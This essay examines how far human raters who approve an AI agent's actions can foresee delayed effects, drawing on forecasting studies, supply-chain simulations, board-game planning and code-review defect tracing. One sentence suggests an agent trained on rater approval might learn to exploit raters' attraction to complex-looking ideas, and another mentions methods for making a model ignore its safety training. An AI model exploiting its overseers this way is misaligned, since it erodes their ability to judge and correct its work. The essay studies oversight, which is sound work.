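The slow growth in error is encouraging mostly for reviewing an action after it has started to have effects. The surrogate index uses outcomes measured in the first years of a trial, but a rater approving a schema change has no outcomes to use. The shop could copy the method by checking which programs reported errors on the first day and predicting the first month from those. That forecast might be quite good even if the rater's forecast at approval was useless.

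### Optimism in 66 projects

Seven trials are too few to say much about people's general tendencies. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask others to predict the results of their studies, has collected forecasts from more than 4,700 people. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which received 53,298 forecasts. Of these projects, 66 had results.

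On average, people predicted larger effects than the studies found. The average forecast for a treatment was still a good guide to its actual effect, so people could tell stronger treatments from weaker ones. Breitung and Knüppel's correlation test can find the same combination of bias and information in forecasts that fail an error test.

DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend correcting the bias by shrinking forecasts. Suppose the shop's raters predict how much various changes will speed up the checkout page, and the changes deliver on average 40% of the predicted improvement. The shop could multiply every prediction by 0.4, so that forecasts of 20% and 5% become 8% and 2%. Shrinking keeps the changes in the same order, but it can reverse a decision. If a change must speed up the page by at least 4% to justify its cost, it would look worthwhile at a forecast of 5% but not at 2%.

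Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but experts in a study's field were no more accurate than anyone else. People who were more confident in their predictions tended to be less accurate, which suggests that a rater's stated confidence shouldn't decide which approvals get a second look. But DellaVigna and Vivalt found that some people were accurate across many studies, and they suggest giving those people's forecasts more weight.

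This optimism can persist despite direct evidence against it. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues asked PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners to forecast the results of a field trial, and told a randomly selected group of them that a pilot of the same intervention had found no effect. The forecasters overestimated the intervention's effect, and those told about the pilot barely changed their forecasts. Those who considered themselves more expert in the subject were especially resistant. For a rater, the equivalent of the pilot would be a test run in which the agent's fix made no difference.

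All of these forecasts were about outcomes that researchers had decided to measure, usually because they hoped to change them. Damage from an agent's action often appears where nobody was checking, as with the garbled names. People who overestimate a change's benefits may also overlook its side effects, but the 66 projects can't show whether they do.

### One expert and the average of many

Individual forecasts contain a lot of error that their average doesn't show. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, measured this error with a simple online task that nearly 10,000 people performed under 18 sets of instructions. The instructions differed in about one paragraph, which might offer a payment or tell workers how others had done. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the results for three payment rates and asked them to predict how hard people would work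 under the other 15 sets of instructions.

The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results, though with only 15 treatments the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Its average error was 5% of the average score, compared with 8% for an individual expert, and it was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. The experts had three related results in front of them and were predicting an immediate effect, since workers did the task as soon as they had read the instructions.

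How much averaging helps depends on how much of the error people share. If everyone has a shared error $b$ and an independent error with variance $s^2$, the expected squared error of an average of $n$ forecasts is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

As a rough illustration, if the 5% is the shared error and the 8% is the total for one person, then $s^2 = 64 - 25 = 39$. The average of five people's predictions would have an error of about $\sqrt{25 + 39/5}$, or 5.7%. Most of the possible gain comes from the first few people, and DellaVigna and Pope also found a large improvement from averaging only five experts.

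Otis, in *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large randomized experiments. An individual expert picked the more effective of two policies 65% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The average forecast of 30 experts picked it 86% of the time. If each expert had a 65% chance of being right about every pair, independently of the others, a majority vote of 30 would be right about 95% of the time. The average forecast was right less often than that, so the experts probably shared some mistakes or found some pairs much harder than others.

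Non-experts also did best when choosing between options. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, undergraduates, business students and online workers ranked the treatments about as well as the academics did. In each group, an individual's ranking correlated with the true order at only about 0.4. The non-experts did worse at predicting the size of the effects, mainly because they misjudged how hard people would work overall.

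When an approval prompt shows only one proposed action, the rater has to judge whether it would do more good than harm, which depends on the size of each. This is harder than comparing two actions. If the agent offered two ways of splitting the name column, a rater could choose the better one without knowing how risky either was. However, the rater could still approve a bad plan if both were bad and leaving the column alone wasn't an option.

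### Predicting which AI research idea will work

Some of the evidence closest to an agent's technical work comes from AI researchers who predict the results of experiments in their own field. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ideas, such as two methods of getting a language model to ignore its safety training. Each pair came from a single conference paper that had tested both ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that won on more of them counted as the better one.

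Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and assigned five to each of five topics. The researchers read detailed descriptions of 45 pairs of ideas, without the results, and spent an average of 9.1 minutes on each judgment. The majority vote picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues identified those researchers from their answers to the same questions, so some were probably just lucky.

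Forty-five pairs is a small sample, so a group that gets 22 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs were also a challenging subset of a larger test. Wen and colleagues' system, a language model trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, scored 64.4% on these 45 and 77% on the full set of 1,585. Experts would probably have done better on the full set too.

The researchers agreed with the majority vote on their topic 75.1% of the time. Because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The researchers therefore had little shared opinion for a vote to reveal, which may be why pooling helped Otis's policy experts but not these researchers.

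Neuroscientists did better at a related task. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), experts shown two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result, picked the real one 63.4% of the time. Language models averaged 81.4%. The experts' score is close to Otis's 65%, the other expert score that beat chance, but the tasks are too different to treat this as a general rate.

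AI models seem to need special training to help with such predictions. Models such as OpenAI's o3 (2025) did no better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' pairs. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), training on past results raised a small model's accuracy on similar comparisons from 20.13% to 77.1%. A shop could in principle train an assistant on its own past changes, but only if it had recorded their outcomes.

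Wen and colleagues also found that experts often fell for mathematically complex ideas that didn't work. Nobody had designed the ideas to exploit that weakness, but an agent trained on raters' approval might learn to exploit it.

### From trials to a single approval

A rater has far less time than the people in these experiments. Bernard expected his seven surveys to take about two hours in all, or 17 minutes a trial, while a rater may approve an action in ten seconds. More time may not help much. DellaVigna and Pope found that online workers who took longer made smaller errors, but there was much less evidence of this among the other groups. Time probably matters more to a rater, who can use it to open the nightly program and see whether it reads the old column, than to people forecasting a trial, who couldn't look up the answer.

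Software may be easier to predict than people, because whether a deleted column breaks a program follows from the code, while the effect of a cash grant depends on what thousands of families decide to do. If so, people's accuracy in forecasting social programmes understates how well raters can foresee software crashes. It is a better guide to how well they can foresee consequences that depend on how people react, such as whether customers will put up with a redesigned page.

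A trial measures an average effect over hundreds of people, but a rater has to judge one action. Suppose a type of change raises the risk of a fault from 5% to 15%. A rater could know this exactly and still not know whether a particular change will cause a fault, because 85% of such changes will be followed by none, and a third of the faults that do follow would have happened anyway. The rater also has to judge whether this change resembles the earlier ones, since an agent that has just received a new model or new tools may not produce the same effects as it did last month. Statisticians call this the problem of transportability. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (Forastiere, Li and Baccini, 2024) discusses it alongside confounding, the kind of distortion that made schema changes look protective.

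Raters have the advantage of judging many similar actions, so they could learn from the results. DellaVigna and Pope conjecture that regular feedback would improve people's forecasts considerably. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate, but repeat forecasters in general were not, so practice alone may not be enough.

It would also make sense to choose raters by testing them. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, rank, citations and work on the topic didn't predict which academics were more accurate. Accuracy on one treatment did predict accuracy on the others, especially among non-experts. A non-expert who was 100 points closer on one treatment was on average 30 points closer on the rest, compared with 9 points for an academic. The shop could ask candidates to predict the results of a few old schema changes, where it already knows what happened,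 rather than assume that its most senior engineer will predict well.

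## Laboratory tasks that vary delay and complexity

Delay and complexity often rise together, so when raters foresee late consequences badly in real cases, it is hard to tell which one causes the errors. Researchers can separate the two in a laboratory by having people run a small simulated business and changing its rules. Most of these experiments score how well people run the business, which is only an indirect measure of how well they predict its behavior.

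### The beer game

Four people play a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the customer below them and order more from the supplier above, and an order takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy 4 cases a week until week 5, then 8 a week for the rest of the game.

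*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper later published in a journal, analysed 11 rounds of the game with 44 players in total. The one small change in demand produced large swings in orders and stock. Players ran short and ordered heavily, then had far too much beer when the orders arrived. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, although customers never bought more than 8.

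Sterman compared the players with a simple ordering rule that used only the information available to them. Teams' costs averaged ten times those of the rule at its best settings. He discarded most of his 48 games because of bookkeeping errors. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings, so the remaining players were probably a little better than average.

In simplified notation, the rule for an order in week $t$ is

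$$O_t = \max\left(0,\; L_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta\, Q_t)\right)$$

where $L_t$ is the demand the player expects, $S_t$ is the stock, $Q_t$ is the beer on order that hasn't arrived, and $S'$ is a target. The number $\alpha$ is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and $\beta$ is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The best value of both is 1. When Sterman fitted the rule to people's actual orders, the average $\beta$ was 0.34, and only five players had a value above two-thirds.

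For example, suppose a player is 10 cases short, tries to make up 65% of the shortfall each week, and receives nothing for three weeks. Ignoring ongoing sales, the total order depends on $\beta$ as follows.

| Share of outstanding orders taken into account | Cases ordered over three weeks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 |
| 0.34 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 9.6 |

One player managing the factory under the settings in the first row raised orders to 50 cases a week, and the factory's stock later peaked at 69.

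A rater could make the same mistake when the shop's website is slow. The agent proposes adding a server, which takes ten minutes to start. A minute later the site is still slow, so the agent proposes another, and the rater approves that too. Each approval looks reasonable until ten servers start at once. The rater would need little foresight to avoid this if the approval screen listed approved actions that hadn't yet taken effect.

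Sterman doubts that managers in real firms forget their own orders. He thinks the problem is that outstanding orders are spread across many competitors, each of whom sees only their own. Several raters who approve the work of several agents could easily have the same problem.

After the game, most players also blamed customers for the swings that the players themselves had caused. When asked to sketch customer demand, they drew a steep rise followed by a fall, and many were shocked to learn that it had been nearly constant. They often concluded that they needed better demand forecasts, but these would not have stopped a player who ignored outstanding orders from ordering too much.

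Ignorance of demand doesn't fully explain the swings either. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ran a similar game in which every player knew how likely each level of demand was. Orders still became more variable further up the supply chain.

Sterman didn't vary the delay in the beer game, so his results don't show how much it contributed. With one-week deliveries, the swings might have been smaller, or players might still have done badly for other reasons.

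### Varying the delay and the feedback

Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied delay and feedback separately. Each player set a factory's production for 30 periods and paid for any surplus or shortage of stock and for every change in production. Making more also raised sales when the feedback was positive and lowered them when it was negative. Diehl used five strengths of feedback and delayed its effect by zero, two or four periods. The scores below are the lowest possible cost divided by the player's cost, so 1 is perfect.

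| Delay | Strength −0.6 | −0.3 | No link | +0.3 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.703 | 0.640 | 0.435 |
| 2 periods | 0.450 | 0.666 | n/a | 0.566 | 0.529 |
| 4 periods | 0.438 | 0.546 | n/a | 0.662 | 0.493 |

Stronger feedback, whether positive or negative, lowered scores, though the evidence for this effect was weak for positive feedback. Delay had no detectable effect. The average score across the four link strengths was 0.551 with no delay and 0.535 with the longest delay.

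This is weak evidence that delay is harmless. Only nine players finished, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Diehl also told them the strength and delay of the link before each trial, information a rater seldom has. And players could see the main result of each decision immediately, because changes in production affected the stock at once and only the side effect on sales was delayed.

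In a later experiment, Özgün and Barlas (2012), in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, asked 24 engineering students to bring a stock of T-shirts to 200 and hold it there for 40 simulated days. Eight students had delays of 2 to 11 days between their decision and production, and knew there was a delay but not how long it was. Another eight had production that responded abruptly to some decisions and hardly at all to others. The last eight had a feedback loop that pushed the stock further from the target once it had strayed. All the students also played a basic version without these complications before and after.

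Only the delayed games had worse results than the basic ones. Players typically cut production, saw the stock keep rising, and kept production low until the stock fell well below the target. Özgün and Barlas subtracted the error that even an ideal player couldn't avoid, so the wait alone doesn't explain the result. The difference from the first basic game could still be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the difference from the last basic game was very clear.

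The way the effect arrived also mattered. In some games the effect of a decision built up gradually, and in others nothing happened until a fixed day, when the whole effect arrived at once. If the gradual kind has an average delay of $D$ days, the share of the effect that has arrived by day $t$ is

$$1 - e^{-t/D}$$

With $D = 8$, about 12% of the effect arrives on the first day, which gives the player an early hint, whereas a fixed delay of eight days gives no hint for a week. Lengthening the delay hurt players more when the effect arrived in a burst. If raters are like these players, an approval that leads to a trickle of complaints is easier to correct than one that lets a backup expire, even if the average delay is the same.

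Feedback seems to have done no harm in this experiment because it was strong only when the stock was far from the target, and players got close to the target quickly. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people managed a new product in a simulated market, and strong feedback severely reduced their performance relative to what was possible. Özgün and Barlas list Diehl and Sterman's *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995) among the studies in which both feedback and delay did harm. But their list is only a rough guide, because it also wrongly cites Diehl's 1989 experiment as evidence that delay does harm.

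The findings are easier to reconcile if performance depends on whether people can see the effects of their decisions in time to correct them. Diehl's players could see the main effect immediately, but Özgün and Barlas's delay group could not. A rater who approves a schema change often can't see its main effect immediately either, and may never see it.

### Whether delay and complexity add or multiply

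Suppose raters have an average error of 0.06 for simple actions after a day and 0.09 after a month, and an error of 0.10 for complex actions after a day. If delay and complexity simply add, the error for complex actions after a month will be 0.13, because the extra delay costs 0.03 in both cases. If it is 0.18, delay does more damage to predictions about complex actions. The size of this interaction is

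$$I = (E_{\text{complex, month}} - E_{\text{complex, day}}) - (E_{\text{simple, month}} - E_{\text{simple, day}})$$

which is 0 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

There is good theoretical reason to expect delay and complexity to interact. Suppose a feedback loop runs once a day and multiplies any error by 1.1 in a simple system and by 1.5 in a complex one. The difference is small after one day, but after ten days the errors are 2.6 and 58 times their original size. Without a loop, a long delay may not make a consequence any harder to foresee, as with a certificate that expires on a known date.

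Diehl's table allows a rough test because it combines different delays with different strengths of feedback. With negative links, raising the delay from zero to four periods lowered the score by 0.025 for the weak link and 0.120 for the strong one, as the theory predicts. With positive links, the same change raised the score by 0.022 for the weak link and 0.058 for the strong one. With nine players, either pattern could be due to chance.

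Özgün and Barlas found a significant interaction between the length of the delay and how abruptly the effect arrived. They did not systematically combine delay with feedback or with uneven responses, and they suggest that these complications might do harm together even though they did none separately. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the effects of delay and complexity add or multiply.

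Whether delay and complexity interact can also depend on the units. Suppose a simple task costs $100 with a short delay and $200 with a long one, while a complex task costs $200 and $400. The longer delay adds $100 to the simple task and $200 to the complex one, which is an interaction in dollars, but it doubles both costs, so there is no interaction in ratios. A study of raters would have to choose its measure before looking at the results, and the skill score is the obvious choice if the aim is to estimate a horizon. The study would also need to include simple actions with late effects and complex actions with early ones, because the longer workflows that raters approve tend to have both more delay and more complexity.

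### Planning depth in a board game

Board games allow a more direct estimate of how far ahead people look. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) examines whether skilled players plan more steps ahead than novices. Chess is so complicated that researchers struggle to measure planning depth in it, while many laboratory puzzles end within a few moves, so nobody can plan further than that. A study that asked raters only about consequences on the first day would have the same ceiling, because it couldn't distinguish among raters who can foresee more than a day ahead.

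The game they used is an enlarged form of tic-tac-toe, described in an earlier version of the study (van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues, 2021). Two players take turns placing tokens on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. To see why placing a token that threatens to complete two different rows wins, a player must look three moves ahead: placing that token, the opponent's block of one row, and the token that completes the other.

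The researchers inferred planning depth from people's moves. They built a computer model that evaluates possible moves, extends the most promising lines of play, and chooses the move that seems to lead to the best position. Its adjustable settings include how far it searches. The researchers fitted the model using inverse binomial sampling, according to *Human planning in large state spaces*, a University of Oxford abstract of a talk about this research.

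1. Take a position from a real game and run the model repeatedly until it happens to choose the same move as the person. The model includes some randomness, so its choice varies.
2. If this takes $K$ attempts, estimate the logarithm of the model's probability of choosing that move as

$$-\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{K-1}\right)$$

A match on the first attempt scores 0, and a match on the third scores −1.5.

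3. Add up the scores over all the person's moves, and look for the settings that give the highest total.

The researchers credit a player with deeper planning if the model reproduces that player's moves better when it is set to search further ahead. They also checked the model against response times and eye movements, which makes it more plausible that its search resembles what people do.

The estimated depth increased as players became more skilled. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places this finding in an old debate about whether experts mostly look further ahead or mostly recognize familiar patterns. The distinction matters less for a study of raters, because a prediction gets the same score either way. One engineer might foresee the nameless invoices by tracing the nightly program step by step, and another by remembering that deleted columns usually break something in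 accounting. But recognition may fail when an agent does something unfamiliar, so the two engineers might not foresee equally far on new kinds of action.

The researchers can also use the model to study play under time pressure. Players with less time can consider fewer lines of play, so they would probably plan less far ahead. The same may be true of raters who have only ten seconds per request. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning raters ten seconds or ten minutes for the same request.

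A planning depth can't be converted into hours or days. A step in this game is placing one token, however long the player thinks, and nothing on the board changes between moves. Three steps of an agent's work could take three seconds, or three months if one of them is waiting for a quarterly report. The number of possibilities at each step also differs between the game and an agent's work. An empty board allows 36 × 35 × 34 = 42,840 sequences of three moves, which a player could in principle list from the rules, but nobody can list everything that customers and other programmers might do after a schema change.

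### Whether practice lengthens foresight

Practice improved performance in several of these tasks. Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers behind the board game, said in Medical Xpress (2023) that even a fairly modest amount of practice can make people plan more deeply. Diehl's players improved over 13 trials, and Özgün and Barlas's players improved in all three groups.

However, what people learned with delays didn't carry over well. The students who had practised with delays did no better at the basic game the second time, although they had played as many games as those who had practised with uneven responses or feedback, who did improve. They may have learned to handle particular delays without getting better at controlling stock in general. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, average performance improved with experience, but strong feedback harmed experienced players'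 performance as much as beginners'.

One reason may be that a board game gives quick and unmistakable results. A player who overlooks a threat loses a few moves later and can see why. When consequences come late, people can learn the wrong lesson from practice. If the shop's raters skip a backup 50 times, they save time with each skip, and skipping may have become a habit by the time somebody needs an old column. A more recent article, *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, addresses this danger.

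Recognizing that a task is difficult doesn't seem to be enough to handle it well. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), people's explanations of their decisions showed that they had noticed what made the task complex, but they couldn't deal with it effectively with either of two feedback formats. A rater may likewise correctly flag a request as complicated but be unable to foresee its consequences.

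Personality or thinking style is probably a poor basis for choosing raters. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of 33 experiments from 1978 to 1997, found no single measure of cognitive or learning style that explained people's results, though most features of task complexity had significant effects.

### Steering and predicting

People can control a system well without predicting much. A thermostat keeps a room warm by reacting to the current temperature. Similarly, a player with quick feedback can make a small change, see what happens and adjust. A rater can do the same if the agent can work in small, reversible steps, for example by splitting names for 100 customers and checking the result before doing the rest. The rater then needs to foresee only the effects of the next step. This doesn't work for deleting the old column, which can't be undone once the backup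 has expired.

Poor control of a system is also uncertain evidence of poor prediction. Diehl points out that people may go wrong because they lack information, misunderstand the task, or don't see how their decisions lead to outcomes. A player in the beer game might correctly predict a surplus next month and still order more because an empty warehouse is costing money today. Researchers could test whether players foresee the surplus by asking them, before each order, to predict their stock one, four and eight weeks ahead.

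The simulated businesses have only a few rules, which stay the same throughout each game. Once a factory manager in the beer game learns that new beer takes three weeks to arrive, they can rely on that delay. But the shop's software changes whenever another team edits it, and the agent may change with its next update, so raters would probably gain less from practice than the players do. Ma likewise said that researchers still need to connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life.

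## What code review records show about foreseeing later defects

Software teams have decades of dated records of real approvals and what followed them. In code review, a programmer submits a change to a shared program, often as a *pull request*, and a colleague approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. The team merges approved changes into the program. It may discover a defect in a change that afternoon or two years later, and then repairs the defect or *reverts* (undoes) the change.

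A code reviewer, like a rater who allows an agent's schema change, has to approve the change before anyone sees the results. But reviewers can ask for a better version, and they usually have more time. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports a median wait of about 24 hours for all the necessary approvals. Reviewers aren't reading the code for much of that time, but a rater with ten seconds and a command line will probably still do worse than most of them.

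### Tracing a defect back to its approval

The records show when somebody fixed a bug but seldom which change caused it. In *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005) introduced a method, now called SZZ after their initials, that identifies the change automatically in four main steps.

1. Find a change that fixed a bug, usually from a bug number in the programmer's note.
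2. List the existing lines that the fix altered or deleted.
3. Look up which earlier change last touched each of those lines.
4. Set aside any earlier change that came after the bug report, unless there is other evidence against it, because it can't have caused a bug that somebody had already reported.

In their example, the fix for bug 42233 affects three lines that had last been changed on 12 February, 23 May and 10 June 2003. A user reported the bug on 3 April, so only the February change could have caused it. The delay from that change to the report is 50 days, but the delay to the fix is at least 118 days, so a study has to use one end point throughout. If the team also logged when a reviewer approved the February change, the study can measure the delay from the approval instead.

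The February line divides a number by zero. A reviewer could have spotted that at the time without predicting anything, even though the bug took 50 days to surface. SZZ measures how long a fault stayed hidden, which may be much longer than the time a reviewer would have had to look ahead to catch it. A study of foresight would have to separate faults already in the code at approval from those that arose only when something else changed later.

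SZZ also makes many mistakes. Śliwerski and colleagues could link only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse, a programming tool, and 55% of those in Mozilla, a browser project, to a change that fixed them. The other bugs drop out of the data before the tracing begins.

To check the tracing, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, collected fixes in which the developers had named the change that caused the bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) tested several versions of SZZ on that collection and on fixes to the Linux kernel. The basic version flagged an average of 1.96 changes per fix on the first set and 1.76 on the second. If each bug had a single cause, at most 51% and 57% of the flagged changes could have been correct. A version that keeps only the most recent candidate best balanced wrongly flagged changes against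 missed causes. But whenever the true cause is an older change, that version reports too short a delay, which would distort an estimate of a horizon.

If a fix only adds lines, such as a missing check, SZZ has no older line to trace. SZZ can also identify the wrong change. After the shop's schema change, another team would probably repair the nameless invoices by editing the nightly program. SZZ would then attribute the failure to the last edit of the line that reads the old column, perhaps made years earlier, instead of to the deletion that caused it. SZZ is least reliable for damage in a distant part of the system, which is probably the hardest kind for a rater to foresee.

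Even with these errors, the records can provide a baseline forecast. In Eclipse, about 11% of file revisions later needed a fix, compared with 42% in Mozilla. The Eclipse changes that led to fixes touched 7.5 files on average, and the others touched 2.6. Someone who knows only the size of a change can therefore predict later fixes with some skill. A reviewer should get credit for foresight only for beating that forecast.

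### What reviewers notice

Few code review comments concern defects, even though many programmers review code mainly to find them. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing code. Of the 570 comments they sorted from 200 review discussions, 14% concerned defects and 29% suggested improvements such as more readable code. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 pointed out logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and six raised high-level problems.

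Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, give similar figures. About 15% of comments indicated a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability, meaning how easy the code will be to work on later. Their paper is a two-page summary of a talk and gives no sample size.

These figures don't fully support the paper's title. The share of comments that mention defects doesn't show what share of the defects reviewers caught, as the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* argues. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments and 15 of them each identify a different real defect. The reviewers caught 75% of the defects if the code had 20, but only 10% if it had 150.

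The comments on maintainability may show the most foresight. A reviewer who objects that a function will be hard to change next year is predicting a year ahead. Neither study checked whether such predictions came true, so a low share of defect comments is poor evidence that reviewers foresee only a short way ahead.

Reviewers say they are limited by how well they understand the code. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. One explained that judging the wider impact of even a small change often means reading far more code than the change contains. 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects.

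Czerwonka and colleagues found that programmers considered 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third time there. Usefulness also fell noticeably once a change covered 20 or more files. The programmers judged comments on their own code, and they may well dismiss a warning about a problem that is a year away. Still, a rater who approves an agent's work across a large system may be reviewing almost everything for the first time. The shop could give each rater one area to get to know, such as the customer database.

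### Defects after release

Comments show what reviewers looked at but not what they missed. To study what they missed, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, examined four releases of three open-source projects. Qt is a framework for building applications, VTK draws three-dimensional graphics and ITK analyses medical and other images. For each component, roughly a folder of code, they measured the share of recent changes that had been reviewed and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release.

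Reviewers had seen every change in 222 of the 254 defective components of Qt 5.0.0, or 87%. That share alone doesn't show that review failed, because reviewers had seen every change in 90% of all its components. The counts that McIntosh and colleagues give allow a fairer comparison, between the defect rates of components that were fully reviewed and those that weren't.

| Release | Defective, if every change had a review | Defective, if some changes had none |
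|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Full review was associated with fewer defective components in both Qt releases and with more in VTK and ITK. McIntosh and colleagues tested whether fully reviewed components had fewer defects, and found a significant result only for Qt 5.1.0. They also fitted models that controlled for each component's size, complexity, earlier defects and number of authors. In these models, the share of reviewed changes helped explain defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK but not in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK.

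Reviewer participation mattered more consistently. In all three releases with enough data to check, fully reviewed components with more undiscussed changes tended to have more defects. This is a warning for agent approval, where people normally approve without commenting. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, the team's 2015 extension, also found a significant link between reviewers' expertise in the code and its quality.

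These effect sizes are less certain than they sound because McIntosh and colleagues round every positive prediction up to a whole number. They estimate that a Qt 5.0.0 component has five additional defects if authors approved at least 84% of its changes themselves, but the unrounded figure could be 4.1. Likewise, the "at least one defect" they predict for poorly reviewed components could be 0.1 before rounding.

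These findings don't show how far ahead reviewers can foresee defects, because McIntosh and colleagues didn't separate short delays between a review and a fix from long ones. The changes came from the six months before a release and the fixes from the six months after it, so the delay could be anything from days to a year.

### Counting late defects

Suppose the shop does separate reviewed changes from unreviewed ones. It has 1,000 of each (an invented figure) and traces defects back to both groups.

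| Defects per 1,000 changes | Reviewed | Unreviewed | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 10 | 30 | 67% |
| Months two to six | 20 | 25 | 20% |

The last column comes from dividing the reviewed rate $R(d)$ at delay $d$ by the unreviewed rate $U(d)$:

$$\text{share prevented} = 1 - \frac{R(d)}{U(d)}$$

Judging whether the protection from review fades over time requires comparing reviewed changes with unreviewed ones. The reviewed changes had twice as many late defects as early ones, but the later period is about 20 times as long, so defects had more time to appear. There were 20 late defects among the reviewed changes and 25 among the unreviewed ones. If the unreviewed changes had instead caused 60, review would have prevented 67% of defects in both periods. If they had caused 20, review would have prevented no late defects.

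The defect rate of unreviewed code serves the same purpose as the baseline's error in a skill score. Unlike a skill score, though, the result measures everything that review prevented, including faults that reviewers noticed directly rather than predicted.

It also takes a lot of data. With 1,000 changes in each group, the difference in late defects is only 5. If defects occur independently, the standard error of that difference is about √(20 + 25), or 6.7, so the 20% difference could easily be luck. The shop would need about 7,200 changes in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors. The difference of 20 defects in the first week is already more than three standard errors.

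Tracing errors make review's effect appear to fade more than it does. If SZZ wrongly attributed 10 extra late defects per 1,000 changes to each group, the rates would rise from 20 and 25 to 30 and 35, and the share of late defects that review appears to prevent would fall from 20% to 14%. Old bugs are probably harder to trace than new ones, so review's effect could seem to fade with delay simply because the tracing gets worse.

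### Rejections, risky changes and tests

The shop's comparison has bigger problems than sample size. One is that nobody finds out what a rejected change would have done. Suppose 60 of 1,000 proposed changes would cause trouble within six months, and a reviewer rejects 100. If the reviewer picks those at random, about 54 of the remaining 900 will cause trouble (6%). If the reviewer catches 30 of the harmful ones, the rate among merged changes falls to 3.3%. The shop sees only the 3.3%, so it can't tell whether the reviewer was perceptive or that month's proposals were unusually safe. It also never learns how many of the rejected changes were harmless. Raters' logs have the same gap unless somebody runs the rejected actions in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the system.

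The rejected changes are not a random sample either. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests by people and AI agents and found that attributes of the submitter had the most influence on whether a change was merged. An approval may therefore reflect trust in the submitter more than a prediction about the change. That trust can be well founded, but it works like a base rate and won't help a reviewer spot a bad change from a trusted colleague.

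Reviewed and unreviewed changes differ too. Suppose risky changes cause 60 late defects per 1,000 changes without review, routine ones cause 10, and review halves both numbers. If 80% of the reviewed changes are risky but only 20% of the unreviewed ones are, the reviewed group will have 25 late defects per 1,000 changes and the unreviewed group 20. Review will then appear to increase defects even though it halves them. A similar difference may explain the ITK figures, if ITK's busiest components had more review and more bugs.

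The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Nine of the Qt components with the most defects handled communication through serial ports, and reviewers had seen at most 10% of the changes to them. Programmers had begun that code in an experimental area with lax rules, and it might have been buggy even with review. McIntosh and colleagues also had to drop Android and LibreOffice, because they could link only 2% and 14% of those projects' changes to a review. A change without a recorded review may have been reviewed elsewhere, such as by email. The shop could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which low-risk changes get a reviewer.

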